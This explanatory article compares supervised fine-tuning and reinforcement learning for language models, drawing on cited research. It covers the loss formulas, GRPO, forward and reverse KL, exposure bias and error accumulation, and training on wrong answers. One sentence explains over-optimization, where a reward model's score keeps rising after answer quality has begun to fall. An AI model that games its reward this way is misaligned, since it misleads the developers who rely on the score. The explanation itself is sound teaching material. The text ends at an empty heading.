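# What supervised fine-tuning can teach a language model compared with reinforcement learning

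## How do supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning each change a model?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL) are the two main methods for training a language model further after it has learned to predict text. In SFT, developers train the model to make a set of example answers more probable. In RL, the model writes its own answers, a scoring procedure grades them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more probable. Developers of chat assistants and coding agents usually use both. Researchers disagree about how far the two methods teach different things, and how much of the difference between the resulting models comes from the data, the length of training or the starting model.

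### Tokens, policies and rollouts

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called the softmax turns these scores into probabilities that sum to one. To produce an answer, a program draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until it draws a special end token. The probability of a whole answer is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it.

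Pretraining sets a model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network, by training it to predict the next token in trillions of tokens of text. The resulting base model continues text, so it may not answer a question. Asked for the capital of France, it might continue with more questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy, an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's (2026) textbook on the training that follows pretraining.

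Researchers in reinforcement learning call the model a policy, meaning a rule that gives a probability to every possible answer to a prompt. A rollout is one complete answer sampled from the policy. A demonstration is an example answer that the model is trained to imitate, and the demonstrator is the person or model that wrote it. Text is on-policy if the model being trained generated it, and off-policy otherwise.

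### Supervised fine-tuning

SFT takes a set of prompts with demonstrations and lowers one quantity, the loss, which Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, write as the negative log-probability of the demonstration, summed over its tokens:

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ of a demonstration of $T$ tokens, $y_{<t}$ is the sequence of tokens before it, and $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with parameters $\theta$. Training averages this sum over the dataset. A token to which the model already assigns probability 0.99 adds only 0.01 to the loss, while a token with probability 0.01 adds 4.6, so most of the loss comes from low-probability tokens.

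Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same loss as pretraining, but its data consists of prompts with good answers. The prompt's tokens do not count toward the loss, so the model learns to produce answers and not users' questions. SFT also adjusts the model in smaller steps. Lambert cites OLMo 2, an open model, whose developers used a peak learning rate (which sets the size of each adjustment) of 0.0003 in pretraining and 0.00001 in SFT.

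### Reinforcement learning

RL needs a reward, a number that says how good an answer is. The objective is to make the average reward of the model's own answers as high as possible, usually with a penalty for moving far from the model that the training started from:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\, r(x,y) \,\right] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

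The first term is the expected reward over rollouts $y$. The second is the KL divergence, which measures how far the current policy's probability distribution is from that of a frozen copy of the starting model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. A large $\beta$ keeps the policy close to that copy. According to Lambert, many developers who train models on mathematics and code now switch this penalty off.

In reinforcement learning, the reward usually comes from one of two sources. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, developers train a reward model to predict which answer people prefer, and that model's score becomes the reward. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the answer, for instance by comparing it with a known result or running unit tests on generated code.

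Neither a reward model's verdict nor a unit test says directly how to change the parameters. The policy gradient gets around this. The expected reward is a sum, over all possible answers, of each answer's probability times its reward. Changing the parameters leaves the reward of a given answer alone and alters only its probability, so the calculation needs nothing from inside the checker. In practice the program samples some rollouts and scores them. It then works out, for each rollout, the direction in parameter space that would make it more probable, and steps in that direction by an amount proportional to how good the rollout was:

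$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\, A(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\right]$$

The weight $A$ may be the raw reward. More often it is the advantage, which is the reward minus a baseline such as the average reward for that prompt. A positive weight raises the probability of the rollout and a negative weight lowers it. (The formula leaves out the KL penalty, which developers either subtract from the reward or add as a separate term.)

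Much recent work computes the advantage with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method from the company DeepSeek. GRPO samples a group of rollouts for the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each rollout's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If one rollout in a group of four is right, it gets an advantage of about +1.7 and the three wrong ones get about −0.6 each.

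### A worked example with three answers

Suppose a model can give only three answers to a question, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and only the second is right. Each answer has one logit.

For SFT, the demonstration is answer 2. With a softmax, a gradient step that raises an answer's log-probability changes that answer's logit in proportion to one minus its probability, and each other logit in proportion to the negative of its answer's probability. One SFT step therefore moves the three logits in proportion to −0.6, +0.7 and −0.1.

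For RL, let the reward be 1 for answer 2 and 0 otherwise, with no baseline and no KL penalty. The model samples answer 1 in 60% of rollouts and answer 3 in 10%, and these contribute nothing because their reward is zero. It samples answer 2 in the other 30%, and each of those rollouts contributes the same −0.6, +0.7 and −0.1 as SFT. The expected RL step is therefore −0.18, +0.21 and −0.03, which is in the same direction as the SFT step and 0.3 times its size.

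With a learning rate of 1, the SFT step changes the probabilities to about 0.32, 0.59 and 0.09. The expected RL step changes them to about 0.52, 0.38 and 0.10. Either method would put nearly all the probability on answer 2 if repeated long enough.

The factor of 0.3 is the model's chance of being right, and it matters more as that chance shrinks. If answer 2 had a probability of 0.001, the SFT step would be larger than before, while the expected RL step would be close to zero. When four rollouts are sampled at a probability of 0.3, the group contains no right answer 24% of the time. All the rewards are then equal, so every GRPO advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. At 0.001, this happens in about 249 groups out of 250. However, SFT requires somebody to supply answer 2, while RL requires only a way to recognize it.

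### Forward and reverse KL divergence

The KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. Let $P$ be a target distribution and $Q$ the model:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y) \log \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

This is the forward KL. It averages over answers drawn from the target, and it is large when the model gives little probability to something that the target often produces. The reverse KL, $\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, P)$, averages over answers drawn from the model, and it is large when the model often produces something that the target rarely does. The two can rank the same models differently. Take a target that splits its probability almost evenly between two answers, and compare a narrow model, which has settled on one of them, with a broad model, which covers both but wastes probability on a third:

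| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.01 | | |
| Narrow model | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.59 | 0.63 |
| Broad model | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.78 |

Forward KL favors the broad model, and reverse KL favors the narrow one. Researchers call these tendencies mode covering and mode seeking, respectively. A mode is a region where a distribution has much of its probability.

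SFT corresponds to forward KL. Its loss, averaged over demonstrations, differs from the forward KL between the demonstrators' distribution and the model only by a constant that training cannot change. RL with a KL penalty corresponds to reverse KL, as Lambert derives. Its target is the starting model's distribution with each answer's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and the results rescaled to sum to one. In the three-answer example with $\beta = 0.5$, the right answer's probability is multiplied by about 7.4 before rescaling, and the target probabilities are 0.21, 0.76 and 0.03. The two wrong answers keep their old ratio of six to one because the penalized optimum preserves the starting model's relative probabilities among answers with equal reward.

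### Mixed methods and the usual order of training

Several common methods combine parts of SFT and RL. In rejection sampling, the model writes many answers to each prompt, a reward model or a program picks out the good ones, and developers use those as demonstrations for ordinary SFT. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, describe rejection sampling as using the SFT gradient with a weight of 1 on correct answers and 0 on incorrect ones, which is one sign of the formal link between SFT and RL.

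Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. In its simplest form, the teacher generates answers and the student learns to imitate them, which is SFT on model-written demonstrations. In on-policy distillation, the student generates the text and the teacher scores each token. A token gets a positive weight if the teacher assigns it a higher probability than the student does, and a negative weight if the teacher assigns it a lower one.

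The standard recipe after pretraining dates from InstructGPT, which OpenAI described in 2022. OpenAI first used SFT on roughly 10,000 examples, then trained a reward model on comparisons for 33,000 prompts, and finally ran RLHF on 31,000 prompts. Tülu 3, an open recipe that the Allen Institute for AI released in 2024, uses SFT on about a million examples, then training on about a million preference pairs, and finally RL with verifiable rewards on about 10,000 prompts. SFT usually comes first, largely because RL needs a model that already gives usable answers.

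Later recipes combine SFT and RL in more complicated ways, so a finished model's behavior rarely comes from one method alone. DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 with SFT on filtered reasoning samples, then with large-scale RL. It followed this with another round of SFT on about 800,000 examples, most of them rejection-sampled from the RL-trained model, and then more RL. Lambert estimates that R1's RL took about 5% as much computing time as its pretraining, a share that has since grown at the leading laboratories. Xiaomi started MiMo-V2-Flash with general SFT, then trained specialist models with further SFT and RL, and merged their skills into one student model by on-policy distillation.

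### Four differences between the methods

In the three-answer example, SFT and RL change the model in the same way. Real training differs from that example in four ways, and the debate over what each method can teach depends on those differences. The mixed methods are useful here because each changes only some of the four.

| Method | Who writes the text | Direct push against bad text | Signal | Target |
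|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on human demonstrations | A person | No | Every token | A text |
| Plain distillation | The teacher | No | Every token | A text |
| Rejection sampling | The model itself | No | Every token of the answers that pass | A result, reached by copying texts |
| RL with GRPO | The model itself | Yes | One score per answer | A result |
| On-policy distillation | The student | Yes | Every token | The teacher's probabilities |

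SFT trains a model to reproduce the text of a demonstration, while RL trains it to produce a result that passes a check. Suppose that answer 3 in the example is also right, but the demonstration still shows answer 2. The SFT step stays the same, so it lowers the logit of answer 3 by 0.1 even though that answer is correct. The expected RL step changes the logits of answers 1, 2 and 3 by −0.24, +0.18 and +0.06, which raises both correct answers. Most real questions have many acceptable answers that differ in wording and approach, and SFT favors the ones in its dataset. RL reinforces any answer that passes the check, which is an advantage only as long as the check measures the right thing. With a learned reward model, the score can keep rising after the quality of the answers has begun to fall, which is called over-optimization.

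A 500-token demonstration gives SFT 500 targets, while a pass-or-fail check on a 500-token rollout gives RL at most one bit of information. GRPO applies the same advantage to every token in the rollout, so a sound step in a failed solution gets the same negative weight as the mistake that made it fail. Some RL methods train a second network to estimate a separate value for each token, which takes considerable memory. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of SFT, because many of the 500 targets concern the demonstrator's wording and have no bearing on whether the answer is right.

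**Bad answers.** SFT trains only on good answers. In the example, it lowered the probabilities of answers 1 and 3 only because probabilities must sum to one. RL with rewards of 1 and 0 and no baseline also learns only from good answers, since a wrong rollout has weight zero. Subtracting the average reward, 0.3, gives a rollout of answer 1 a weight of −0.3, which moves the logits by −0.12, +0.09 and +0.03. This negative signal directly lowers the probability of the bad answer, but it raises the other wrong answer as well as the right one. Averaged over all possible rollouts, the step is still −0.18, +0.21 and −0.03, because the baseline doesn't change the expected gradient. It reduces the noise that comes from estimating the gradient with a limited number of rollouts, as every real training run does.

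SFT and RL differ in who writes the training text. RL trains the model on its own rollouts, which it already produces with some probability. A demonstration may contain a step that the model would almost never take, so SFT can introduce material that RL would have to find by chance. In practice the difference is a matter of degree, since large RL systems often train on rollouts from a slightly older copy of the model, and rejection sampling runs SFT on the model's own text. When the text comes from an outside demonstrator, the SFT loss trains the model to predict each token from the demonstrator's preceding words, but when people use the model, it has to continue from its own.

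## Do errors accumulate in a model trained only on correct examples?

If a model favors "17" during SFT where the demonstration has "19", the loss goes up, but the model still predicts the next token from text containing "19". In use, it has to continue from its own "17". Researchers call this mismatch between training and use exposure bias. Text containing such mistakes may be missing from the training data, so further mistakes may be more likely. The harm depends on how often the model goes wrong and whether it can recover.

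### The bound from imitation learning

The concern that errors accumulate is older than language models. Imitation learning trains a policy from an expert's behavior, such as a human driver's steering. In its simplest form, behavior cloning, the policy learns to predict the expert's action in each recorded situation. A cloned driver that drifts toward the edge of the road reaches positions that are missing from a careful human's recordings. SFT is behavior cloning in which the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token.

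Stéphane Ross and Andrew Bagnell worked out in 2010 how bad the drift can get. Suppose that a policy makes a mistake with probability $\varepsilon$ per step, measured in situations that the expert visits, and that the task has $T$ steps. In the worst case, the policy never recovers from its first mistake and loses one point at every step from then on. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, give a short version of the argument. The first mistake falls on step $t$ with probability $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}$ and costs $T-t+1$ points, so the expected loss is

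$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}(T-t+1) \;\le\; \varepsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2} \;\le\; T^2\varepsilon$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the policy loses about 4.9 points over 100 steps and 18.8 over 200, so doubling the number of steps nearly quadruples the loss. If the policy recovered immediately from every mistake, it would lose only 0.1 points over 100 steps and 0.2 over 200.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The policy first learns from the expert's demonstrations. It then performs the task itself, and the expert labels each situation it reaches with the action the expert would have taken. The policy trains again on all the data collected so far, and the cycle repeats. The policy therefore learns what to do in the situations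 that its own mistakes create. The extra loss is at most about $uT\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is now the error rate in the policy's own situations and $u$ is the most extra loss that one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over right after it. When the expert can recover within a few steps, $u$ is a small constant and the loss grows only in proportion to length. When a mistake can't be repaired, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the growth can again be quadratic.

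For a language model, DAgger would need an expert to supply the next token for very many half-finished and partly wrong texts. That is impractical for people, though a teacher model can do it, as in on-policy distillation. Early researchers on text generation tried remedies that were easier to carry out. Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015), in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, replaced some of the correct preceding tokens with tokens sampled from the model, and did so more often as training went on. They used the method in their winning entry to an image-captioning competition. However, *Parallel Scheduled Sampling* (2019) points out that training with this method has to generate tokens one after another, which makes it slow. The target token also stays the same when the text before it changes. If a demonstration reads "Paris, France" and the model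 has replaced "Paris" with "Rome", the model is still trained to predict "France" next.

Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, went further by using RL. Their method, MIXER, starts with ordinary imitation and gradually moves to a policy gradient on the model's own output, so that, in their words, "the model is trained as it is tested." The reward is a standard score for translations or summaries.

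### A popular calculation and its assumptions

LeCun (2024), then Meta's chief AI scientist, used a simpler calculation to argue that models that write one token at a time are "doomed". If each token has a probability $e$ of taking the text outside the set of correct answers, an answer of $n$ tokens is correct with probability $(1-e)^n$. With $e = 0.001$, this is about 37% for 1,000 tokens and 0.005% for 10,000. The formula doesn't depend on the training method, so it applies equally to models trained with RL. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but asks whether real systems meet its assumptions that errors are independent and can't be repaired.

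The formula also assumes a constant error rate. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) instead divides tokens into a few key ones, which carry the meaning of the whole text, and many others that grammar and context make almost certain. Uneven error rates alone don't make long answers more reliable. If 100 key tokens out of 10,000 each have an error rate of 0.01 and the others have none, the answer is error-free 37% of the time, the same as with a uniform rate of 0.0001. Long answers become more reliable than the formula implies if we also assume that the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text. This assumption is plausible for an essay but less so for a long calculation, where every line may contain a step that can go wrong.

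In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) draw a more hopeful conclusion from the same formula. If a model gets each step right with probability $p$, its chance of finishing without a mistake falls to one half after $\ln(0.5)/\ln(p)$ steps. This is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%, so a small gain in accuracy makes much longer tasks possible. In their tests, OpenAI's GPT-5 looked up and added 2,176 numbers in a single answer with at least 80% accuracy. Under the formula, that would require an error rate of about one in 10,000 additions.

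The same study tested whether errors are independent. The researchers gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. At each turn they named one word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but within 15 turns even the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models, with 32 billion parameters, was more likely than not to have made an error. The researchers then rewrote the conversation history to contain a chosen share of wrong totals. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, even though the scoring checked only whether each new addition was correct. Models with over 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect after a correct history, but they too got worse after a faulty one. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. It doesn't affect the chance of a first error,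 but it makes an answer with one error likely to contain more.

Qwen3 models trained with RL to reason before answering did not have this problem. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed level even when every earlier total was wrong. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of RL, though. The reasoning models were given a history without their earlier reasoning and worked out each turn afresh, and removing the history also helped models that do not reason. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, two of the large models that did self-condition, had also been trained with RL.

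### Evidence on accumulation and recovery

He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, tested whether a model writes worse after its own text than after a human's. They trained a language model on Wikipedia articles, then had it continue passages from real articles and passages it had written itself. If exposure bias were serious, the continuations of real text should have been much better, and the gap should have widened with longer passages. Automatic quality scores differed by about 1% at most, and the gap did not widen between 20 and 60 tokens. Human raters saw a gap of about 1% in quality and 3% in consistency with the preceding text.

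The researchers also shuffled the words in the passages the model had to continue. Scores fell by 6% to 10%, but the drop shrank as the model wrote more, which they call self-recovery. However, the scores mostly measure whether the output resembles ordinary prose, and a text can become fluent again while keeping a false claim. One sample fluently continued a biography of Frank Headlam, an Australian air force officer, but included the false claim that he flew Japanese Zero fighters after the war. Recovering fluency is of little use in a chain of thought (written reasoning before a final answer) if a wrong number remains.

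*Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora, El Asri and colleagues, 2022) reached the opposite conclusion. The researchers had GPT-2 (117 million parameters) continue 20,000 Wikipedia passages up to a length of 512 tokens. They used a copy of GPT-2 trained further on Wikipedia as the expert, and measured error as the divergence between the two models' predictions. The total error over $T$ tokens would be $T\varepsilon$ if errors did not accumulate, and would approach $T^2\varepsilon$ if they accumulated as fast as the bound allows. The researchers found near-quadratic growth. Perplexity, the usual measure of how well a model predicts text, tracked the error per step almost perfectly but tracked the accumulated error poorly.

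The effect is much smaller than the shape of the curve might suggest. The excess over $T\varepsilon$ was 61% when the model always chose its most probable token, 39% when it sampled from its full distribution, and 25% with more random sampling. These totals, 1.25 to 1.6 times the minimum, are far below the quadratic bound, which at 512 tokens allows 512 times the minimum. Since the model was the same in each case, part of the accumulation came from the way tokens were chosen. Always choosing the most probable token tends to make small models repeat themselves. In one example, GPT-2 repeated a sentence about a naval blockade over and over.

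Length may account for part of the disagreement. Arora and colleagues found that the excess grows roughly in proportion to length, so an excess of 39% at about 500 tokens would be about 5% at 60 tokens, which is not far from what He and colleagues observed. The comparison is rough because the two studies use different measures. Both used small models that wrote ordinary prose, where it is hard to say what counts as an error.

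In *Backtracking When It Strays*, a study of long mathematical reasoning, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) used SFT to distill Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-120b into a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 student. They compared the student's next-token predictions after its own reasoning with its predictions after the teacher's, and found that the KL divergence between them grew with the length of the text. They take this as evidence of accumulating errors, but the evidence is weak because two correct solutions that take different routes would also lead to increasingly different predictions.

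The teacher's predictions diverged in the same way. When the teacher continued the student's text, it gave the student's tokens lower probabilities than the student did, so its feedback mostly discouraged those tokens and offered little positive guidance. The researchers call this reversed exposure bias. It is a problem for DAgger-like methods, which assume that the expert knows what to do in any situation the learner reaches. It also casts some doubt on the measurements of Arora and colleagues, whose stand-in expert had to judge another model's faulty text.

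The researchers then tried to fix both problems through the training data. In their method, the student writes a solution while the teacher monitors the probability of each step. When this falls too low, the program goes back to the step where it dropped most sharply and has the teacher continue from just before it. The program joins this correction to the student's faulty text with a word such as "However", and the student then learns from the combined text by ordinary SFT. With Qwen3-32B as the teacher, the student's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, was 34%, compared with 21% after SFT on the teacher's own solutions, over eight attempts at each of the 30 problems. A variant that left out the faulty steps, keeping the student's sound beginning and the teacher's continuation, still reached 32%. Most of the improvement therefore didn't depend on seeing mistakes. With gpt-oss-120b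 as the teacher, the gain over SFT on the teacher's solutions was smaller, from 43% to 47%.

### When length matters in theory

The mathematical results also seem to contradict each other. Ross and Bagnell's bound shows how much a policy with a given error rate can lose, but not whether training produces such a policy. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that in the example Ross and Bagnell used to show that the loss can grow quadratically, behavior cloning matches the expert perfectly after a single demonstration. They therefore looked for a limit that applies to any learner. They proved that, given $N$ demonstrations of $H$ steps each in a world with $|\mathcal{S}|$ possible situations, for every learner there is some problem where the loss is at least proportional to $|\mathcal{S}|H^2/N$. This holds even if the learner can query the expert while it acts, as in DAgger. The proof relies on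 situations that the learner has never seen and that its other experience tells it nothing about.

A neural network is different, because it uses the same parameters at every position, and what it learns at one step carries over to others. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analyzed this case for the log loss, which is the loss that SFT uses. For an expert that always acts the same way in the same situation, they proved that with probability at least $1-\delta$

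$$\text{expert's reward} - \text{learner's reward} \;\le\; 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of demonstrations, $R$ is the largest possible total reward, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies that the learner can represent. Length does not appear in the formula. The proof bounds the chance that the learner departs from the expert anywhere in the whole sequence. For this chance to stay the same as sequences get longer, the error per token has to fall, and it can, because longer demonstrations provide more tokens from which to learn the same parameters. In terms of LeCun's formula, $e$ shrinks as $n$ grows.

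The result assumes that the learner can represent the expert's policy exactly, that the complexity of the set of policies does not grow with length, and that the total reward has a fixed limit. A single pass-or-fail check on a final answer meets the reward condition. If every step earns its own reward, $R$ grows with length, and the loss grows only in proportion to length. When the expert can give different answers to the same prompt, as people and language models do, the loss is still independent of length if the total reward has a fixed limit. However, it shrinks more slowly with the number of demonstrations $n$, as $1/\sqrt{n}$ instead of $1/n$.

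Foster and colleagues tested the prediction by training networks to imitate other networks. In a simulated walking task and an Atari game, longer episodes did not increase the loss. The loss did grow with length in a language task where a model had to close a series of open brackets in the right order. They attribute this growth to the more complex policy that longer bracket sequences require.

The least realistic assumption for language models is that the student can represent the teacher's distribution exactly. A student with 4 billion parameters probably cannot match a teacher with 120 billion. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) showed in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that, in this case, next-token training can select a model whose squared distance from the teacher's distribution is larger than that of the best available model by a factor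 that grows with sequence length. Any training objective that adds up separate losses for each token has this weakness, even if it queries the teacher about the student's own text. A method without this weakness exists, but it takes too much computation to be practical. The theorem does not cover RL with a reward for the final result, because that objective is not a sum of separate losses for each token.

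| Result | Can the learner represent the expert? | Shared parameters? | Limit on total reward | Growth with length $H$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rajaraman and colleagues | Yes | No | Grows with length | Loss grows as $H^2$ |
| Foster and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Fixed | None |
| Foster and colleagues, consistent expert | Yes | Yes | Grows with length | Loss grows as $H$ |
| Rohatgi and colleagues | No | Either | Fixed | Squared distance from the expert can grow as $H$ |

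Imitation therefore doesn't necessarily cause errors to accumulate. Errors are likely to accumulate when the student model is too weak to imitate its teacher well, or when longer tasks are also more complex. Both conditions are common when developers distill long reasoning into small models.

### Long reasoning and irreversible actions

A model can recover from a wrong step in a chain of thought by checking a result, noticing a contradiction and trying again before it gives a final answer. In a position paper that reports no measurements of its own, *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority*, Shen, Qin and colleagues (2026) argue that under uniform SFT "the model never learns to recover from failure", because every demonstration implies that all the preceding steps were correct. The argument is sound for demonstrations without mistakes, but the problem comes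 more from the data than from the loss. If a demonstration contains a wrong turn and its correction, as reasoning models' output often does, SFT trains the model to imitate the correction too. RL gives the model practice with its own mistakes without anyone having to write them into a dataset, but it reinforces recovery only if the model sometimes recovers.

Agents, which act through software tools over many steps, are more exposed to accumulating errors because their history fills up with their own earlier actions. Sinha and colleagues also found self-conditioning on agent benchmarks that include web shopping and household tasks in a text-based simulation. Some actions also can't be undone, such as sending an email, making a payment or deleting the only copy of a file. Knowing how to recover is then of little use, and $u$ in DAgger's analysis is large. LeCun's formula is a fair model of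 these actions if $n$ counts only them. An agent that takes 200 irreversible actions completes the task without a serious mistake 82% of the time if each is right with probability 0.999, and 13% of the time if each is right with probability 0.99. Training can help only by making the first mistake rarer. RL can do this in a simulated environment that developers can reset after each failure, while SFT depends on demonstrations that cover the situations in which the agent is likely to go wrong.

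## What can wrong answers teach that good examples cannot?

When an agent fails in a simulated environment, it produces a wrong answer and gets a low score. RL can use both to train the model against such answers, while SFT teaches a model what to write but doesn't directly teach it what to avoid.

### Where the probability goes

In the three-answer example, the model gives answers 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and only answer 2 is right. Suppose the model samples answer 1 and training penalizes it. With a learning rate of 1, the step changes the logits by −0.4, +0.3 and +0.1, and the probabilities become about 0.44, 0.44 and 0.12. The logits of answers 2 and 3 rise in proportion to their existing probabilities, so the outcome depends on how the model ranked them before. Answer 2 gains about seven times as much probability as answer 3, although it was only three times as likely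 before the step.

One reply to the objection is that SFT also makes bad answers less likely, because probabilities sum to one. Rewarding right answers does produce the same average update over all possible rollouts as penalizing wrong ones, since the two schemes differ only by a constant baseline.

However, SFT on answer 2 lowers the probability of answer 3 even if answer 3 is also right, while a penalty on answer 1 raises the probability of both. SFT also trains the model only on text that appears in the demonstrations. Suppose a model often drops a minus sign when it uses a method that no demonstration uses. SFT can correct this habit only as a side effect of other changes. A wrong solution sampled from the model contains the mistake, so a penalty on that solution acts on the mistake directly.

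A penalty carries less information than a demonstration, though. If only answer 3 were right, penalizing answer 1 would mostly make answer 2 more likely, and the model would have to sample answer 2 and be penalized again before answer 3 became much more likely.

### Training with only rewards or only penalties

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, tested the two halves of the RL signal separately. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, on 7,500 problems from the MATH dataset, with eight rollouts per problem. In one run the model learned only from correct rollouts, and in another only from wrong ones. They measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. The table shows their results in percent.

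| Training | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Correct rollouts only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong rollouts only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Wrong rollouts, plus correct ones at a tenth of the weight | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

Penalizing a model's wrong answers, without training it on any correct ones, raised its first-attempt accuracy on MATH by 12.5 points, nearly as much as GRPO did. Given 256 attempts, the model still solved as many problems as before training, while a model trained only on its own correct answers solved fewer. The AIME results at 256 attempts are less reliable because AIME has only 30 problems, and the gap between 46.7% and 53.3% is two problems.

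The researchers attribute the difference to diversity. When training rewards one correct solution, the model becomes more likely to produce it again and earn another reward, while other correct solutions lose probability. Entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens, dropped quickly in the run with only correct rollouts and stayed close to its starting level in the run with only wrong ones. Since the two objectives are identical on average, the difference must come from how real training departs from that average, such as by using only a few rollouts per problem and making several updates with each batch.

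Penalties work best on a model that already ranks the right answers fairly high. In a second experiment, Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with its reasoning mode switched off. Penalties alone raised its MATH accuracy to 94.0%, close to the 94.5% the same model reached with reasoning switched on, so they probably brought out an ability it already had. Training on correct rollouts alone gave no improvement. The study used only Qwen models, which are strong at mathematics for their size. Performance began to fall after hundreds of steps of penalties alone, but adding correct rollouts at a tenth of the weight prevented this decline.

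In other comparisons, training on correct answers alone produced most of the improvement. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) compared GRPO with repeated rejection sampling, in which the current model writes four answers per problem and trains only on the correct ones. An improved version of rejection sampling also limits how much each batch can change the model. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this version reached an average accuracy of 56.1% on three mathematics benchmarks, against 56.3% for GRPO and 23.6% before training. On Llama-3.2-3B, a smaller model from Meta, it reached 27.6%, against 28.4% for GRPO and 13.1% before training. The model learned faster with rejection sampling for about the first 100 rounds. Then its entropy dropped to a low level, its progress slowed, and GRPO overtook rejection sampling.

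Xiong and colleagues also found that some penalties do harm. They trained the Llama model with a plain policy gradient, using rewards of +1 and −1 and no baseline. Leaving out problems on which every rollout was wrong improved the result more than any other single change. GRPO automatically excludes these problems because all their advantages are zero, and the researchers attribute most of its lead over the plain method to this. The harm may arise because, as in the three-answer example, most of the probability taken from one wrong answer goes to other wrong answers when right answers are rare. Penalties alone may have worked for Zhu and colleagues because right answers were not rare, since their starting model already solved 63% of MATH problems at the first attempt.

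*NFT* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model needs RL to benefit from wrong answers. Its method, negative-aware fine-tuning, uses a supervised loss and treats the model's current distribution as a mixture of its correct and wrong answers, weighted by how often each occurs. In the three-answer example, the correct part has a weight of 0.3 and puts all its probability on answer 2. The wrong part has a weight of 0.7 and gives answers 1 and 3 probabilities of 0.86 and 0.14. Because the mixture is known, an estimate of one part implies an estimate of the other. Training can therefore fit the wrong part to the wrong answers by ordinary maximum likelihood, and this adjusts the correct part, which becomes the new model.

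The researchers trained two Qwen models on about 17,000 mathematics questions and averaged their accuracy over six benchmarks. The table includes DAPO, a refined version of GRPO.

| Method | Learns from wrong answers? | 7B model | 32B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 31.6% | 29.6% |
| Rejection sampling | No | 48.3% | 52.8% |
| Negative-aware fine-tuning | Yes | 51.7% | 59.2% |
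| DAPO | Yes | 51.2% | 59.9% |

A supervised method that uses wrong answers performed about as well as RL. Rejection sampling did worse than RL in this experiment mainly because it discarded the wrong answers. Correct answers still accounted for about four fifths of the larger model's improvement.

Training a model on correct answers doesn't always make its answers less diverse. Costello, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Think, Prune, Train, Improve*, gave Gemma-2-2B four rounds of SFT on its own correct solutions to grade-school problems, and its pass@20 (the share of problems it solved at least once in 20 attempts) rose from 76.0% to 83.2%. Each round used only 2,000 examples, so the training may have been too short to reduce diversity.

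### Locating the mistake

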